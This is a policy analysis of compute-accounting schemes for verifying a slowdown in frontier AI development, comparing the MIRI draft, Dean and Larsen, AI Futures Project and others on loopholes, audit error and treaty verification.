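Under a cap on single training runs, inspectors have to decide where one run ends and the next begins. They don't have to decide this if they account for all the compute a company uses over two weeks. They would count the hundred small runs that the MIRI draft would permit one after another as 280,000 GPU-hours (10,000 H100s for 28 hours), whatever the company calls them. They would count repeated fine-tuning and the training of copies for a later merger in the same way.

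The MIRI draft counts the compute used to train on model-generated data, but not the compute used to generate it. Dean and Larsen would count both, including the compute used for answers that the firm discards. Unlike Aguirre's method in the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, theirs doesn't require anyone to trace a model's history.

Experiments matter most here, because a training cap doesn't limit small ones. The MIRI draft addresses them through its research ban. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, researchers may test any idea, but their experiments use the same compute allowance as the next big training run. This should slow research that needs many chips, but it would do little to slow work on an idea that someone can test on a few.

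This accounting still allows large models. A company with a million H100s has 336 million GPU-hours every two weeks. If it may use 20 per cent of them for capabilities work, it can perform about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time at full rated speed, which is 240 times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. The hundred small runs would use less than half a per cent of the allowance. Dean and Larsen want to slow the leading companies, and their scheme would permit models that the MIRI draft is meant to prevent.

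### Research, service and the line between them

Much now depends on how a company classifies its work. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities work and that many cases are unclear. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use the rest of its internal compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. But an auditor has to check that condition, and a company under pressure to slow down has an incentive to classify unclear projects as something other than capabilities work.

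Serving customers can also contribute to research, because a company can train on the answers its models give. Dean and Larsen therefore count those answers as capabilities work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for American regulation, would go further and have companies agree not to train on customer data at all. They would also agree not to buy AI-generated data, since an outside firm could otherwise generate training data as a paying customer and sell it back. Both remedies depend on records that will sometimes be incomplete. Some customers' contracts forbid the company to keep their text, so the log for those requests includes the number of tokens the model handled but no transcript.

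Idle compute is another weakness, because the figure for it is an estimate and, at 7 per cent of the total, it equals more than a third of the whole paced allowance.

### Weighting the chips

No single conversion ratio suits every kind of work, since some chips are better at training and others at generating text. Suppose a company's chips of one type do 30 per cent more research per weighted hour than the official ratio implies. The company could do all its research on those chips and serve customers with the rest. It could then report spending 20 per cent of its compute on research while getting as much done as the official ratio would predict from 26 per cent. Publishing the ratios at least lets outsiders challenge them.

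GPU-hours also don't show the number format, because an hour of chip use counts the same in FP4 as in FP16. A cap on operations does not have this problem.

### Compute outside the account

A company's records can be accurate and still omit work that others do for it. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about external compute and misclassified research, because a company can drift into either without anyone explicitly lying. They would require each company to state in its reports that it does neither.

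ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute by remote access to chips they do not own. For compute that can train the most advanced models, the share is a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. On 16 November 2026, the day before Dean and Larsen published, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if it gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth. To comply, the provider has to find out who its customers are. An account of all compute would need the same information, so that an auditor could match the hours one company says it rented with the hours another says it supplied.

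Firms that never join the scheme are harder to deal with, because they can learn from those that do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely behind. Chinese developers copy outputs, use methods that others have proved, and sometimes steal secrets. A slower leader gives them less to copy, so the article concludes that American companies could slow down without necessarily losing their lead. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues instead that a slowdown by one country alone does not work.

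### Growth within the permitted share

If capabilities work is limited to a share of a company's compute, the amount available for it still grows as the company's total grows. Cutting that share from 66 to 20 per cent reduces the compute for capabilities work by a factor of 3.3. But a company whose computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in November, would regain the original amount in about 15 months. If algorithmic efficiency also rose 3× a year, the company would make up the cut in only seven months.

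Efficiency would probably rise more slowly than that, since the experiments behind it would have lost most of their chips. By this calculation, a fixed share would still mainly delay progress. ChinaTalk argues that an American company that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less of its lead than one might expect, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. This eases the worry that China would catch up, but it also suggests that a slowdown might not last.

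AI Futures Project recommends constant shares but has another criticism of them. Most of the time they gain comes early, while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to gain it later, when the danger is greater and AI systems could help with safety research.

### An error of 6 per cent

Dean and Larsen call the basic method "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at around 6 per cent even under that pressure. This figure is a projection, so it deserves less confidence than an error rate measured in a trial with real companies.

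How much 6 per cent matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6 per cent of the research allowance, a company that reports using 20 per cent of its compute for research might really be using about 21, which hardly matters. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, the true figure could be 26, nearly a third more research than the limit allows. That error would be tolerable in a scheme to slow research somewhat, but it would ruin a near-total halt, because a company limited to 5 per cent could be using 11.

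### Related proposals

AI Futures Project wrote its plan a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the American government to help create ways to slow AI development. The plan sets minimum shares of compute for certain uses, whereas Dean and Larsen set a maximum. For example, companies would have to devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. A minimum of 100 per cent for customers would amount to a pause. Even then, companies could stockpile training data, and people could keep making inference more efficient.

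AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, so under its proposal, auditors would mostly check whether the company had published the work. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for the compute and give the results to its competitors. But companies won't want to run experiments with their best code if they have to publish it. The group would therefore start with a minimum safety share of about 5 per cent, allow some redactions, and raise the figure only if the arrangement produced more safety than capability. In its forecasts, it assumes that the safety work also improves capabilities enough to double the effective capabilities share, from 5 to 10 per cent.

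It also suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Dean and Larsen think compute disclosures could help verify such delays.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prefers a hard cap on a company's total research compute, with a progressive tax below it and a cap on single training runs as a backstop. A fixed cap avoids the main weakness of a percentage cap, which rises as the company buys more chips. The post also proposes taxing the deployment of powerful models if they cause mass unemployment. Reallocation has the opposite effect, because it shifts freed chips to serving customers and could speed up the replacement of workers.

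Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are more hesitant. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues would use incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research, but only after AI had passed set thresholds in automating its own development. They aren't certain that the benefits would outweigh the harm, especially if governments carried out the policy badly. The AI writer Nathan Lambert has a more basic objection. He argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. This applies more to AI Futures Project's plan to adjust the shares according to measured capability than to the account itself, which only measures chips. But without measurements of capability, nobody would know whether a share of 20 per cent was slowing AI progress.

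Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes an approach that needs much less bookkeeping. States would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run approved models, some with the model built into the circuits. The older chips would gradually go out of use. The article suggests that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Until the old chips were gone, though, the new ones could take over serving customers and free the old ones for training, so states would still need some account of what the old chips did.

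### What a treaty would have to add

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on superintelligence and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. These arrangements include no verification or enforcement, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. A treaty that used compute accounts would have to include both, and would have to settle several matters that a scheme for companies can leave open.

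A treaty that accounts for all compute would need an absolute limit. If the limit were a percentage of each company's compute, a developer could raise its research allowance by buying a business that uses its compute only to serve customers. A national total in H100-equivalent hours would prevent this and would also cover government laboratories, which no company scheme covers. Both sides would have to agree on one table of chip weights, one definition of capabilities work and a procedure for changing them. The MIRI draft's declared facilities and continuous monitoring would give inspectors a starting point, but the draft has no category for capabilities research as a whole and no limit on a country's total.

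Auditors would need to satisfy a rival government as well as their own. AI Futures Project thinks auditors with extensive access inside each company should suffice within the United States. To check another country's compliance, it wants hardware measures such as taps on data-centre networks, along with early steps to limit the number of chips that escape monitoring. It says each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a time if a slowdown began without preparation. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine equipment by hand could make unapproved training runs very hard to hide. That seems plausible for large runs, but a mislabelled research project may be harder to spot because it uses the same building and machines as a permitted one.

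A training cap can work with an estimate of FLOP, at least in principle, while a full account of compute requires records of code, datasets and transcripts that the other country would want to see. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections of nuclear tests a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections offered both assurance and a chance to spy, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Fuller auditing of compute involves the same trade-off, and governments would have to decide whether reducing the error to 6 per cent was worth revealing their secrets.

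Negotiators would also have to plan for the treaty's collapse, because reallocating compute leaves the chips in place. If a country withdrew, a company that had been using 20 per cent of its compute for capabilities could immediately use five times as much, and one that had been using 5 per cent could use twenty times as much. AI Futures Project worries that this reserve could cause a very fast burst of progress. Its earlier plan for an international agreement, *AI 2040*, proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as a deterrent.
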